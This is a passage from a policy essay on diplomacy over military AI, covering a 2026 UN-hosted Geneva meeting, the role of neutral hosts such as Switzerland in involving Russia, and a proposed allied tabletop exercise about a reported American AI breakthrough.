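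Smaller countries can host talks that the nuclear powers wouldn't organise. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that governments and outside organisations met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss military AI, the first such meeting under UN auspices. Russia and the United States had opposed the 2025 resolution that led to it. China and the United States both signed the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, but Russia did not. A neutral host such as Switzerland could bring in Russian experts more easily than Britain could, and could begin with nuclear command, where Moscow has said it wants nuclear-armed states to talk first.

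Allies also need their own exercises because they face different choices from an American president. This work has begun among European officials and at a Canadian workshop. A further exercise could begin with Russian missile launchers leaving their bases after reports of a breakthrough at an American laboratory. Players representing Britain, Poland and Germany would have to decide whether to raise their alert levels, what evidence to demand from Washington and who should call Moscow. At least one team should play Russia without knowing whether the breakthrough is real.
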